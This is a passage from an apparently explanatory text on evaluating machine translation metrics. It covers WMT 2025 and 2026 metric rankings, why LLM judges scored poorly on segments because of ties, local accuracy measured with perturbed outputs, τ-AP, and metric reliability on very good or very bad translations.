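In 2025, WMT expanded the test from three language pairs to 16, including English into Maasai, Bhojpuri and Egyptian Arabic. The source texts were harder, and the segments, which had been single sentences until 2024, were closer to paragraphs.

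Three of the 48 metrics covered only three language pairs, so Lavie and colleagues left them out of the averages. These are some of the results for the other 45, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references:

| Metric | Kind | SPA, systems | Cluster | Accuracy, segments | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 1 | 0.489 | 18 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 1 | 0.549 | 5 |
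| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 2 | 0.352 | 31 |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge | 0.811 | 3 | 0.533 | 9 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding | 0.791 | 4 | 0.558 | 1 |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.789 | 4 | 0.554 | 2 |
| BERTScore | Embedding | 0.770 | 6 | 0.553 | 3 |
| BLEU | Overlap | 0.770 | 6 | 0.543 | 6 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained | 0.711 | 9 | 0.530 | 10 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.709 | 9 | 0.539 | 8 |
| Translation-only sentinel | Control | 0.572 | 16 | 0.494 | 17 |
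| CometKiwi 22 | Trained, reference-free | 0.526 | 18 | 0.484 | 20 |
| Source-only sentinel | Control | 0.509 | 19 | 0.193 | 37 |

TASER-Ref had the best overall average, 0.698, and was alone in the top cluster. It prompts o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and uses the reference. A version without references averaged 0.666. YiSi-1 came second with 0.674, just ahead of chrF and GEMBA-v2 with 0.672 each. GEMBA-v2 is a Microsoft metric that prompts GPT-4.1 mini.

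The twelve LLM judges that the organisers ran with one fixed prompt varied widely on whole systems, scoring from 0.849 (GPT-4.1) to 0.527 (Mistral 7B). Mistral 7B did about as well as CometKiwi 22 and worse than the sentinel metric that is given only the translation and so cannot check its meaning against the source.

The source-only sentinel ranked low, as it should. The organisers say the same of the translation-only sentinel, but it beat CometKiwi 22 at both levels and GPT-4.1 at the segment level. A metric could evidently do fairly well in this test by judging how natural a translation sounds.

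For the two language pairs without references, English into Italian and English into Maasai, GEMBA-v2 and TASER-Ref shared the top cluster overall. GEMBA-v2 scored highest at the system level (0.764), and TASER-Ref scored highest at the segment level (0.528).

### Why the older metrics did so well

Lavie and colleagues first checked whether SPA had caused the surprising result. SPA treats a system's score as the average of its segment scores, which is wrong for BLEU and chrF because they combine counts from the whole test set. The organisers therefore recalculated the system-level results with plain pairwise accuracy, which does not need this averaging.

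The order of the metrics barely changed between SPA and pairwise accuracy. chrF's score went from 0.789 to 0.783, COMET-22's went from 0.709 to 0.701, and GPT-4.1's stayed at 0.849. The choice of statistic therefore cannot explain why chrF beat COMET-22. It mainly affected how confidently the metrics could be told apart, since SPA separated them into 20 clusters and pairwise accuracy into only 10.

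The recalculated results can be roughly compared with those of the Microsoft study, which also used pairwise accuracy. BLEU reached 74.6% in that study and 76.7% at WMT25. COMET, a trained metric, fell from 83.4% to 70.1%, even though WMT used a newer version. The two studies covered different languages and averaged their results differently, but COMET seems to have done worse on the new material, while BLEU did about as well as before.

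The organisers suggest several causes: harder texts, longer and therefore fewer segments, and more variation in both the languages and the quality of the translations. Fewer segments would make every result noisier, but would not obviously favour chrF over COMET. The other explanations are more plausible, since COMET-22 was trained on ratings of ordinary sentences, mostly from WMT's 2017 to 2019 campaigns.

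Length is probably not the whole explanation. A team from Nvidia entered SEGALE-QE, which splits a long text into sentences, matches each with its translation, scores the pairs with a version of MetricX and averages the results. It reached 0.654 at the system level and 0.509 at the segment level. MetricX-25-QE, which also uses no reference but does not split the text first, did better, with 0.681 and 0.524. If length were the main problem, splitting the text should have helped, though the comparison is imperfect because matching sentences can introduce errors.

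Language coverage could matter if trained metrics are worse at telling systems apart in low-resource languages. Scoring every system in a language lower by the same amount would not reduce a metric's accuracy, because WMT computes each result within one language pair and the ranking would stay the same.

Using chrF to select the texts may have helped chrF as well, although the organisers do not raise this possibility. The half they dropped before annotation contained many texts whose translations were very similar by chrF, which would have been among the hardest for it to rank. YiSi-1 and BERTScore do not compare characters, so this could explain only part of their success.

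Two further causes involve subsets of the data. COMET-22 matched BLEU only after the organisers removed translation systems that were probably tuned on metrics, and chrF and YiSi-1 did much worse in the languages with poor references.

### Why LLM judges did badly on segments

The LLM judges ranked low on segments, with GPT-4.1 in cluster 18 and Claude 4 in cluster 31, although both were near the top on whole systems. The results suggest that ties were the main cause, a possibility Lavie and colleagues do not discuss.

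The source-only sentinel always predicts a tie, so its accuracy of 0.193 means that about 19% of the pairs were ties. A metric that never predicted a tie and ordered each pair by coin toss would be wrong about all the ties and right about half of the remaining 81%, for an accuracy of about 0.40.

Eleven of the twelve LLM judges did worse than the coin-toss baseline. Claude 4 scored 0.352, yet only GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref beat it at ranking whole systems, so it can clearly tell better translations from worse ones. It probably scored low because it often gave two translations the same score when people had preferred one of them. Accuracy with ties counts every such pair as an error. Tie calibration does not help, because it can turn small differences into ties but cannot break existing ties.

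The two language pairs without references support this. The source-only sentinel's accuracy there was 0.333, so a third of the pairs were tied in the human scores. Claude 4 rose to 0.419, and Command A, a Cohere model, rose from 0.382 to 0.443. CometKiwi 22, whose scores rarely tie, rose only from 0.484 to 0.485.

LLM judges' frequent ties lowered their accuracy less under MQM, where human scores often tie too. For English to German in 2024, the sentinel's accuracy was 0.429, more than twice the 2025 average. Human scores tie less often under ESA because its slider gives annotators a hundred steps to choose from. The switch from MQM to ESA therefore made ties much more damaging to LLM judges' accuracy.

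This explanation does not apply to COMET-22 and MetricX-25, whose scores have many decimal places. They also trailed by far less on segments. COMET-22 was 0.019 behind YiSi-1, compared with 0.206 for Claude 4.

### The 2026 results

The organisers presented the next results in Budapest on 28 October 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a guide to the conference, lists their paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

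The campaign covered 21 language pairs. Running a large model on all of them takes a lot of compute, so WMT asked teams with limited resources to prioritize eight: Czech into German and Vietnamese, Chinese into Japanese, and English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Indonesian and Northern Sámi. Only four of these had been in the 2025 test. The human scores came from contrastive ESA. Garland and Berger point out that nobody could know in advance how those scores would differ from earlier ones, and that several of the languages had no previous human ratings to learn from.

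WMT kept SPA for whole systems but switched from "accuracy with ties" to PDP for segments. The official version of PDP was "screen-based", which presumably means it compared only translations an annotator had seen side by side.

*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reprints some of the organisers' results for the eight priority pairs. They appear below beside the 2025 figures for the metrics that took part in both years:

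| Metric | Kind | SPA 2025 | SPA 2026 | PDP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| bytepop_pro10 | Ensemble | – | 0.918 | 0.733 |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.789 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | Overlap | 0.784 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| gemba-poly | LLM judge | – | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.709 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
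| BERTScore | Embedding | 0.770 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET XXL | Trained | – | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi 22 | Trained, reference-free | 0.526 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces instead of whole words, and an ensemble combines the scores of several models. The dashes mark metrics that were not in the 2025 comparison.

Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's small and fast model, had the highest average of SPA and PDP among the official results, at 0.830. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 0.828 and the ensemble with 0.826. These gaps are tiny, and without significance clusters we can't treat the order of the three as settled. WMT had listed Gemini 3.6 Flash among the baselines it planned to run itself, so the best official result probably came from a general-purpose model with the organisers' own prompt rather than a specialised entry.

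Tencent also tested its own metric, TransRubric, which prompts Gemini 3.6 Flash to check a translation against a list of error types. It averaged 0.832, which is 0.002 higher than the best official result. But Tencent ran it after the campaign, when the human scores were already available, while the official entrants had to submit their results without seeing the human scores, so this small lead is no evidence that TransRubric is a better metric.

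At the segment level, the three leaders were far ahead of everything else in the table. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a PDP of 0.736, against 0.610 for COMET-22 and 0.601 for chrF. The gap was much smaller for whole systems, where chrF was only 0.034 behind Gemini. Again, not every LLM judge did well; gemba-poly, which uses the open model Llama 3.3 70B, had a lower PDP than chrF and both reference-based COMET metrics.

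The comparison puts trained metrics at a disadvantage, because COMET-22 and xCOMET date from 2022 and 2023 while the leading judges use models from 2026. The table omits recent trained metrics such as MetricX-25. It also omits the compact open models mentioned in the organisers' subtitle, so cheaper models may have performed about as well as the leaders.

### How much carries over from year to year

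The system-level ranking changed little from 2025 to 2026. Among the five metrics in the table that took part in both years, the only change in order by SPA was that COMET-22 overtook BERTScore, by 0.004. All five got higher values in 2026, but that probably reflects which systems and languages were in the test, so the values are not comparable between years. Strong LLM judges led in both years, although they were different models.

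The order of the five metrics stayed the same even though WMT had changed four of the eight language pairs, the human protocol and the way it obtained references. The move from ordinary to contrastive ESA therefore seems to matter little for ranking metrics on whole systems. The test is limited, since it covers only five metrics and half of the language pairs were the same.

At the segment level, LLM judges went from well behind chrF to well ahead of it. Newer models account for some of that change, but the switch to PDP probably accounts for a good deal too. A judge that gives two translations the same score gets no credit for that pair under PDP, whereas accuracy with ties counts it as a full error. Measuring the effect of the switch would require computing PDP for the 2025 judges on the 2025 data.

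The fall of trained metrics after 2024, by contrast, appears even when the years are compared on the same statistic, PDP. In DiIanni and Deutsch's results for English to German in 2024, xCOMET's PDP was about three times BLEU's. In 2026, xCOMET XXL had a PDP of 0.540, while spBLEU, a close relative of BLEU, had 0.566. The official version of PDP may differ slightly from theirs, but hardly enough to turn a threefold lead into a deficit.

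The remaining possible causes are the data and the human evaluation protocol, both of which WMT changed in 2025. The 2023 English-to-German translations could help separate their effects, because researchers have since added ESA scores to the original MQM scores. If trained metrics beat chrF by as much under ESA as under MQM on those translations, the protocol is not the cause.

For now, the data seem the more likely cause. Trained metrics came out best in 2024, when the test covered single sentences in three language pairs, but lost to chrF in 2025 and 2026, when it covered longer texts in many more languages. Someone who relied on WMT's rankings in 2024 to choose COMET-22 over chrF would have had the less accurate metric for comparing systems on material like that of 2025.

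## What happens when accuracy is measured within one subset of outputs?

Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, argue that a metric's overall accuracy says little about how it will do on one particular kind of output. They illustrate this with three invented metrics and three invented subsets of outputs, X, Y and Z:

| Subset | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
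|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Overall | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Metrics A and B have the same overall accuracy, but B is equally accurate on every subset, while A does worse than chance on subset Z. Metric C has the lowest overall accuracy but is the best choice for someone whose outputs all belong to Z.

The overall figures are averages that weight each subset equally. If Z made up 60% of the outputs and X and Y 20% each, A would fall to 0.54, C would rise to 0.66 and B would stay at 0.70. The overall order of A and C therefore depends on the share of each subset in the test.

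### Local accuracy

A subset can be any meaningful part of the data, such as one system's translations, one speaker's recordings or outputs of similar quality. **Local accuracy** is a metric's pairwise accuracy within such a subset. The pairs are not the usual ones, however. Instead of two systems' translations of the same text, each pair consists of one output, y, and a deliberately damaged copy of it, y′. If μ(x, y) is the metric's score for output y of source text x, then

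accuracy(x) = (pairs in which μ(x, y) > μ(x, y′)) / (all pairs for x)

Local accuracy is the average of accuracy(x) over the source texts in the subset. If a metric ranks the undamaged version higher in all four pairs for one text and in two of four for another, its local accuracy on those two texts is 75%.

A tie counts as an error because the damaged copy is supposed to score lower. This rule would lower the measured accuracy of LLM judges, which often give equal scores, but the study didn't test any.

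An output and its damaged copy always belong to the same subset, so every pair counted in the overall accuracy is also counted in its subset's accuracy. A metric that came last in every subset could therefore hardly come first overall, although this can happen when people compare outputs from different subsets.

Deviyani and Diaz tested the hypotheses that a metric's accuracy changes from one subset of outputs to another and that the ranking of metrics changes too. The second matters more to someone choosing a metric, because if all metrics lost ten points on a subset, their ranking would stay the same.

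### How to make pairs with a known answer

Damaging an output on purpose, or perturbing it, removes the need for human judges, because the better version is known in advance. For translations and transcripts, the procedure was:

1. Take a real system's output.
2. Pick four kinds of damage at random from those that can be applied to it. A sentence without a name, for example, cannot have its name replaced.
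3. Apply each kind separately to the original, which gives four damaged copies.
4. Score the original and the copies with every metric.
5. Count how often the original gets the higher score.

Deviyani and Diaz damaged translations in nine ways. For the first eight, they removed a word, inserted a random word, swapped two words, added a negation, or replaced a word with a synonym, a pronoun with another pronoun, a name with another name, or a negative word with its positive counterpart. For the ninth, they asked Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, to make the translation slightly worse. They damaged transcripts in five ways, one of which was to replace letters with similar-sounding ones, as in "sed" for "said".

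The test uses four damaged copies because a metric can do unusually well or badly on a single kind of damage. ROUGE-1 counts matching words regardless of order, so swapping two words never changes its score, and its accuracy on swaps is 0 in every subset. A worthless metric can also look perfect on one kind of damage. A metric that simply gives longer texts higher scores would be right every time the damage removes a word. It would be wrong whenever the damage inserts a word or swaps two, because the damaged text would be longer than the original or the same length. Its accuracy over those three kinds would be 33%.

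To check that mixing helps, Deviyani and Diaz compared many combinations of the nine kinds. The more kinds a combination contained, the less a metric's accuracy depended on which ones they were. This was bound to happen because large combinations drawn from the same nine kinds share most of their members. Using four kinds instead of one reduces this dependence by about 60%, but it cannot make the nine kinds representative of the mistakes translation systems make.

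### What changed between subsets

The study covered three tasks:

| | Translation | Speech recognition | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | over 150,000 translations | over 33,000 transcripts | lists of 100 films |
| Produced by | 62 systems | 6 models | 21 algorithms |
| Metrics | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Main subsets | 62 systems | 73 speakers | 21 algorithms |
| Kinds of damage | 9 | 5 | 1 |
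| Did accuracy vary? | yes | yes | yes |
| Did the order of metrics change? | yes | hardly | yes |

The translations came from WMT campaigns up to 2022 and covered English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. The metrics included BLEU, chrF, ROUGE, BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET. The transcripts were of English audiobooks. The recommendation algorithms ranked films for users of a film-rating site, and the metrics for that task measure how many relevant films appear near the top of a list. The only damage applied to these lists was to swap several films.

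The accuracy of all 42 metrics differed significantly between subsets. For translation and recommendation, the order of the metrics changed as well.

The rankings changed less in the real translation results than in the invented table. Individual metrics changed places, but embedding and trained metrics were generally the most accurate and overlap metrics the least. Choosing a trained metric over BLEU would usually have been right.

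For speech, the order of the five metrics was nearly the same for most speakers, probably because they count much the same errors. Two of the metrics, word information lost and word information preserved, always add up to 1, so they should agree on every pair. Yet their test statistics for variation between speakers are 1,328 and 3,956, so the calculation must have treated them differently, perhaps in how it counted ties. That alone could keep one of them ahead of the other for every speaker and make the order look more stable than it is.

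### Comparing two rankings of metrics

Deviyani and Diaz used a statistic called **τ-AP** to measure how much the order changed. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) introduced it in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* because Kendall's τ weights mistakes at the top and bottom of a ranking equally, although people usually care most about the top.

τ-AP goes down the ranking from the second item. For each item, it takes the share of the items above it that really belong above it, then averages those shares and rescales the result. With N items,

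τ-AP = 2/(N − 1) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

where the sum runs from position 2 to N, and C(i) is the number of items above position i that are correctly placed relative to the item there. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

Yilmaz and colleagues give an example with eight items whose correct order is 1 to 8. Two rankings of them have the same Kendall's τ but very different values of τ-AP:

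| Ranking | Kendall's τ | τ-AP |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

τ-AP also depends on which ranking is treated as correct. In the first row, swapping the two rankings changes it from 0.24 to 0.43. When neither ranking is the correct one, as with two translation systems, Yilmaz and colleagues suggest averaging the two values.

Deviyani and Diaz computed τ-AP for every pair of subsets and found clusters of systems for which the metrics rank in a similar order. A metric that works well for one system in a cluster should therefore work well for the others. A developer could choose a metric without running a new test if a known property of the system, such as its algorithm family, predicted its cluster. For translation, though, a cluster may simply contain systems that translate into the same language.

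They also found that the order within a subset often differed considerably from the overall order. However, a very small change in order can produce a low τ-AP. With 14 metrics, swapping only the first two lowers τ-AP from 1 to 0.85, but lowers Kendall's τ only to 0.98. If those two metrics are almost equally accurate, the swap makes no practical difference.

### How large the differences are

Deviyani and Diaz used a chi-squared test to decide whether accuracy varied across subsets. The test compares the number of correct pairs in each subset with the number expected if the metric were equally accurate everywhere. Larger differences give a higher statistic, χ². But χ² also grows with the amount of data, so in a very large study even tiny differences in accuracy are statistically significant.

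For 62 systems, chance alone produces a χ² of about 61, and anything above 80 is significant at the usual 5% level. COMET had 703 and BLEU had 3,529. We can convert these figures into a typical difference in accuracy. If n is the number of pairs and p the metric's overall accuracy, then the standard deviation of its accuracy across systems is

√(χ² × p × (1 − p) / n)

With four damaged copies of each of 150,000 translations, n would be about 600,000. The formula then gives these results, in percentage points, for two possible values of overall accuracy:

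| Metric | χ² | Spread if accuracy is 90% | Spread if accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 703 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| chrF | 2,822 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| BLEU | 3,529 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| BERTScore (recall) | 9,192 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| BLEURT | 19,875 | 5.5 | 9.1 |

The last column gives the maximum, because p × (1 − p) is largest at 50%. COMET's accuracy therefore typically differed by less than two points between systems, too little to concern most users, while BLEURT's differences could easily matter. The first hypothesis is true of both metrics but has practical consequences only for BLEURT.

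Even the larger differences may not come from the systems. Each system's outputs cover a different mix of languages, years and topics. The original BLEURT was trained for English, so if Deviyani and Diaz used that version, it may have done worse on systems that translate into German or Russian. The kinds of damage also vary, because a text without names or pronouns is damaged in other ways. A fairer comparison would use the same source texts, the same language pair and the same kinds of damage for every system.

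The test also treats all pairs as independent, but four pairs share each original and many systems translated the same texts. The differences therefore look more certain than they are.

### How much reordering chance can explain

Metrics with nearly equal accuracy will sometimes swap ranks even if the subsets don't differ in any relevant way. An average system in the study had about 2,400 translations, or about 9,700 pairs. For a metric with 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points if all pairs are independent, and 0.6 if the four pairs from each translation always succeed or fail together. Two metrics whose true accuracies differ by half a point could therefore easily swap ranks.

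To find out how much of the reordering is due to chance, one could split a single system's outputs into random halves, rank the metrics on each half and compute τ-AP between the two rankings. We would have evidence that the system matters only if rankings from different systems agreed less than rankings from two random halves of the same system's outputs. Deviyani and Diaz don't report this comparison, so the size of the effect behind their second hypothesis is unknown.

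Rankings based on human judgements also change from year to year, even when the language pair and type of text stay the same. *Investigating Data Variance in Evaluations of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) ranked the same ten metrics on WMT's German-to-English news translations from each year between 2010 and 2019. Ten metrics form 45 pairs. For most pairs of years, the two rankings ordered more than 10 of those metric pairs differently, and for some, as many as 18.

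Near-ties between translation systems caused much of this disagreement. When Xiang and colleagues removed the pairs of systems that human judges had not clearly separated, the disagreement fell to fewer than five pairs of metrics in most years, and to none in some. But in 2013 and 2017 it still affected 13 pairs. They recommend comparing two random subsets of a dataset before trusting its ranking of metrics. The same check would suit local accuracy, where the subsets are smaller and chance has more influence.

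### Whether the damaged copy is really worse

Deviyani and Diaz also divided the translations for each language pair into 250 equal-sized groups by human MQM score. For English to German, the metrics' accuracy rose almost steadily with quality, and the other two language pairs showed a similar trend. Metrics therefore seem to be unreliable on bad translations, although Deviyani and Diaz acknowledge that damage is also easier to detect in a good translation.

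This effect can be strong. Suppose the reference is "We don't speak Italian" and a system produces exactly this sentence. ROUGE-1 usually combines single-word precision and recall. Removing any of the four words lowers it from 1.00 to 0.86, so it scores the complete sentence higher in every case, and its accuracy is 100%.

Now suppose the system wrote "I don't speak Spanish", which scores 0.50. Removing "don't" or "speak" lowers the score to 0.29, but removing "I" or "Spanish" raises it to 0.57, because both words were wrong. The accuracy is only 50%, although the metric and the kind of damage are the same. It's not clear that ROUGE-1 made a mistake, because "I don't speak" is incomplete but no longer names the wrong language.

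This problem is worse in the recommendation task. One of the algorithms lists films at random, and swapping some of them produces another random list, which on average is just as good. Even a perfect metric would score the original higher no more than half the time. The low accuracy that Deviyani and Diaz found for this algorithm therefore provides no information about the metrics.

The errors deliberately introduced into good outputs may be too obvious. A strong translation system rarely drops a random word or swaps two words, so a metric that detects those errors may still miss the subtle mistranslations such a system does make. Deviyani and Diaz suggest introducing errors that are likely to occur in the subset being tested, or using human judgements despite the cost. Nobody checked their pairs by hand, and only human judgements of real outputs can settle whether metrics are less reliable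 on bad translations.

The paper illustrates its advice on choosing a metric with a hypothetical team building a translation system for a language with little training data. The team uses BLEU while its translations are still poor, because BLEU is more stable at that quality level, and switches to COMET once they improve. The study's own results do not support this advice well. Overlap metrics such as BLEU were generally less accurate than trained ones such as COMET, and BLEU's accuracy varied more across systems than COMET's. Stability alone would not justify choosing BLEU, since a metric can be consistently wrong.

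### What other perturbation tests found

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, did ask people how harmful each kind of damage was. They designed 34 kinds for six tasks, including translation, summarisation and dialogue, and tested 25 metrics. Fifteen annotators rated the harm that each kind does from 0 to 10. Sai and colleagues then compared the drop in a metric's score with the drop in the human one:

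deviation = (human score after damage − human score before) − (metric score after damage − metric score before)

A metric with a deviation near 0 reacts to damage about as strongly as people do. The annotators rated kinds of damage rather than each damaged sentence, so this method doesn't guarantee that every damaged sentence is worse than the original.

Some of the changes were meant to be harmless. Replacing "delicious" with "tasty", or "2 hours" with "two hours", should leave the score unchanged. Deviyani and Diaz, by contrast, count replacing a word with a synonym as damage, so a metric that correctly scores the two versions equally gets the pair wrong. If all nine kinds of change occurred equally often, this could lower a metric's accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. Their example of damage by a language model is also doubtful, because "John mentioned he didn't enjoy the cake she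 made" is a reasonable paraphrase of "John said he did not like the cake she baked".

For translation, Sai and colleagues found that scores from BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, another embedding metric, changed much less than human scores when a negation was added or a name or number was changed. All three were among the metrics that agreed best with human scores in ordinary tests. The result depends partly on scale. If a metric's scores all lie in a narrow range, even a serious error can lower them only slightly, so the metric looks insensitive even if it scores the original translation above the altered one. Local accuracy avoids this problem because it measures only whether the order is right.

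He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested metrics on damaged human-written texts rather than system outputs. For translation, they took two human translations of each text and used one as the reference and the other as the output to be scored, which they damaged by increasing amounts. A metric failed if its average score did not keep falling as the damage increased. Because the test uses averages, a metric can pass and still score many individual texts wrongly.

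A metric's ability to detect a given error can depend on the texts, which supports the idea of local accuracy. When He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries, scores from the standard version of BERTScore did not reliably fall. Different summaries of an article tend to agree more in their opening parts, so cutting the end raised the share of the summary that matched the references, and this cancelled out the loss of content. On the WMT translations, every metric detected the missing text, probably because the two human versions differed by only a few words.

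BLEU passed all of the translation tests run by He and colleagues, although they note that newer metrics match human judgments better. A metric can therefore detect deliberate damage to a text well and still be worse than others at comparing real translations.

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested more directly whether artificially damaged text gives the same ranking of metrics as human scores do. They had language models rewrite references at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They ranked the metrics by how well each metric's scores followed these levels, then correlated that ranking with one based on human scores.

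For answers to questions in Czech, the correlation reached 0.96. It was much lower for translation from English to Czech, Icelandic and Hausa, and from Xhosa to Zulu, ranging from 0.28 to 0.54 when two Llama models produced the damage. For Czech to Ukrainian it was 0.79 to 0.95, but Eigler and colleagues explain that this was partly an accident. The standard ROUGE software discards Cyrillic letters, so ROUGE performed obviously badly on both the damaged texts and the real translations, which made the rankings agree.

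Their method differs from that of Deviyani and Diaz, who damaged system outputs and counted pairs. Still, these correlations are a reason not to choose a translation metric on local accuracy alone, because the metric that best detects artificial damage in a subset may not agree best with human judgments of that subset.

Researchers can also get outputs with a known order of quality without damaging any text. In *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024) used translations that commercial systems had produced every week for six years in 12 translation directions, so the errors were ones that real systems made. They assumed that these systems improve over time and tested how often a metric preferred the newer translation. The assumption is reasonable over several years but can easily be wrong for a single sentence or for two consecutive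 weeks, so the method is better suited to comparing versions of a system than individual outputs.

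## Are metrics less reliable on very good or very bad outputs?

Metrics agree less with people when a test contains only good outputs or only bad ones. This doesn't prove that they judge such outputs worse, because correlations fall whenever outputs are close in quality, and errors in the human scores matter more when the real differences are small. After we allow for both effects, metrics are still weaker on bad translations, and some are much better than others at recognizing very good and very bad outputs.

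One 2019 study compared single sentences and found metrics weakest on bad translations. The same year, WMT's organisers compared whole systems, of which there are far fewer, and found that correlations collapsed among the best ones. This difference in what they compared may explain why the findings seem to contradict each other.

### Single sentences: weaker on bad translations

Fomicheva and Specia (2019), in *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, used 3,360 translations into English from WMT's 2016 campaign. Up to 15 people scored each translation for how much of the meaning it preserved, and the human score was their average, adjusted for how strict each person was. Fomicheva and Specia split the translations at the median score and, in each half, computed Pearson's r between the human scores and each of 20 metrics.

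All 20 had a lower correlation in the worse half. Part of the gap came from outputs identical to the reference, which any reference-based metric scores correctly, but a gap remained when these were left out:

| Metric | All | Worse half | Better half | Better half, no exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPMFcomb | 0.615 | 0.314 | 0.512 | 0.438 |
| Cobalt-F-comp | 0.599 | 0.231 | 0.530 | 0.463 |
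| Meteor | 0.570 | 0.313 | 0.514 | 0.420 |
| chrF | 0.541 | 0.321 | 0.425 | 0.336 |
| BLEU | 0.488 | 0.159 | 0.462 | 0.360 |
| Word error rate | 0.456 | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.387 |

DPMFcomb and Cobalt-F-comp are trained combinations of many simpler measures. Meteor is an overlap metric that also counts synonyms, paraphrases and words with the same stem as matches.

A BLEU score near zero shows that an output differs from the reference, but not how bad it is. For example, one system translated a Turkish sentence as "And Washington also angry" where the reference was "And they are angry at Washington, too." Another system left half of a sentence in Turkish: "Sindirim sisteminizin healthy for it to work." People rated the second translation much lower, at −0.78 against −0.35 on the adjusted scale, but BLEU gave them 0.05 and 0.07. Both share so little with their references that BLEU has almost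 nothing to count.

The order of the metrics changed too. chrF ranked first of the 20 on the worse half but 14th on the better half, excluding exact matches. Cobalt-F-comp rose from 12th on the worse half to first on the better one. Fomicheva and Specia suggest that chrF and Meteor do well on bad translations because they still find partial matches there and give more weight to content words than to words like "the".

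People also judged bad translations less consistently. When the average score was below 50 out of 100, two judges' scores differed by 33.7 points on average, compared with 23.5 for better translations. When the same judge scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by 17.7 points for bad translations and 11.9 for better ones. This noise lowers every metric's correlation with human scores. But the human scores in the main test were averages of up to 15 judgements, which removes most of the noise, so noise probably explains only part of the gap.

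### Whole systems: weaker among the best

The WMT organisers ranked the systems in the 2019 campaign by human score and removed the worst ones step by step. Mathur and colleagues report that the correlation between metric scores and human scores fell in seven of the 18 language pairs. With only the best four systems left, it was close to zero or negative.

Mathur and colleagues doubted that high quality caused the fall in correlation. If it did, the correlation should fall for language pairs whose best systems were close to human translators. Of the four such pairs, it fell for German to English and English to German, stayed the same for English to Russian, and rose for English to Chinese. It also fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

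Mathur and colleagues then kept the number of systems constant. Starting with the worst four (or eight), they moved up the ranking one system at a time and recomputed the correlation at each step. For German to English, BLEU and chrF agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of about −1 on the top four. The two groups share three systems, so swapping one system reversed the result. Across language pairs, they found no consistent trend between the correlation and the quality of the systems.

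Such swings are expected with four systems. If two sets of normally distributed scores are unrelated, their correlation over four points is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. A useless metric would have a one-in-four chance of exceeding 0.5, and a fairly good one could easily have a negative correlation. The collapse among the top four is therefore mostly evidence of noise. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few for this method to show whether metrics get worse as systems get better.

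Small differences in metric scores are still not trustworthy. Mathur and colleagues also compared 1,362 pairs of systems from the same campaign. Most published papers reported BLEU gains of one or two points, and differences of that size matched a real improvement in human scores only about half the time. Even among five quite different metrics, over half of each metric's errors were common to all five, which could reflect a shared weakness or errors in the human scores.

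### How a narrow range lowers a correlation

The correlation between a metric and human scores depends on how much the outputs differ in quality as well as on how good the metric is. Suppose a metric's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and each score is a multiple of the human score plus a random error. If the correlation is r, the part that follows the human score has a standard deviation of r, and the error has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

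Now keep only outputs of similar quality, so that the spread of human scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was. The useful part of the metric's score shrinks to r × u, while the error stays as large as before. The new correlation is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, r′ is about 0.53. The metric makes exactly the same errors as before, but they are now large relative to the small differences it has to detect, so the correlation falls even though the metric is no worse.

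For any u, the metric with the higher r also has the higher r′, so a narrower range can widen or shrink the gaps between metrics but cannot by itself change their order. If the order changes, the cause must be noise or a real difference in how the metrics handle those outputs.

**Outlier systems** are a good test of the formula, because removing them narrows the range sharply. Mathur and colleagues identify them from the human scores alone:

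1. Take the median of the systems' human scores.
2. Take the median distance from that median and multiply it by 1.483.
3. Remove any system that is more than 2.5 times this amount from the median.

The rule uses medians because an extreme system would distort an average and could therefore escape detection. In the earlier example of four systems with human scores of 90, 85, 84 and 60, the median is 84.5 and the typical distance from it is 4.4. System D is 5.5 times that distance below the median, so the rule removes it.

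For English to German in 2019, the rule removes two of 22 systems. The last column below shows what the formula predicts for u = 0.36, a value chosen to fit the first five metrics:

| Metric | All systems | Without outliers | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
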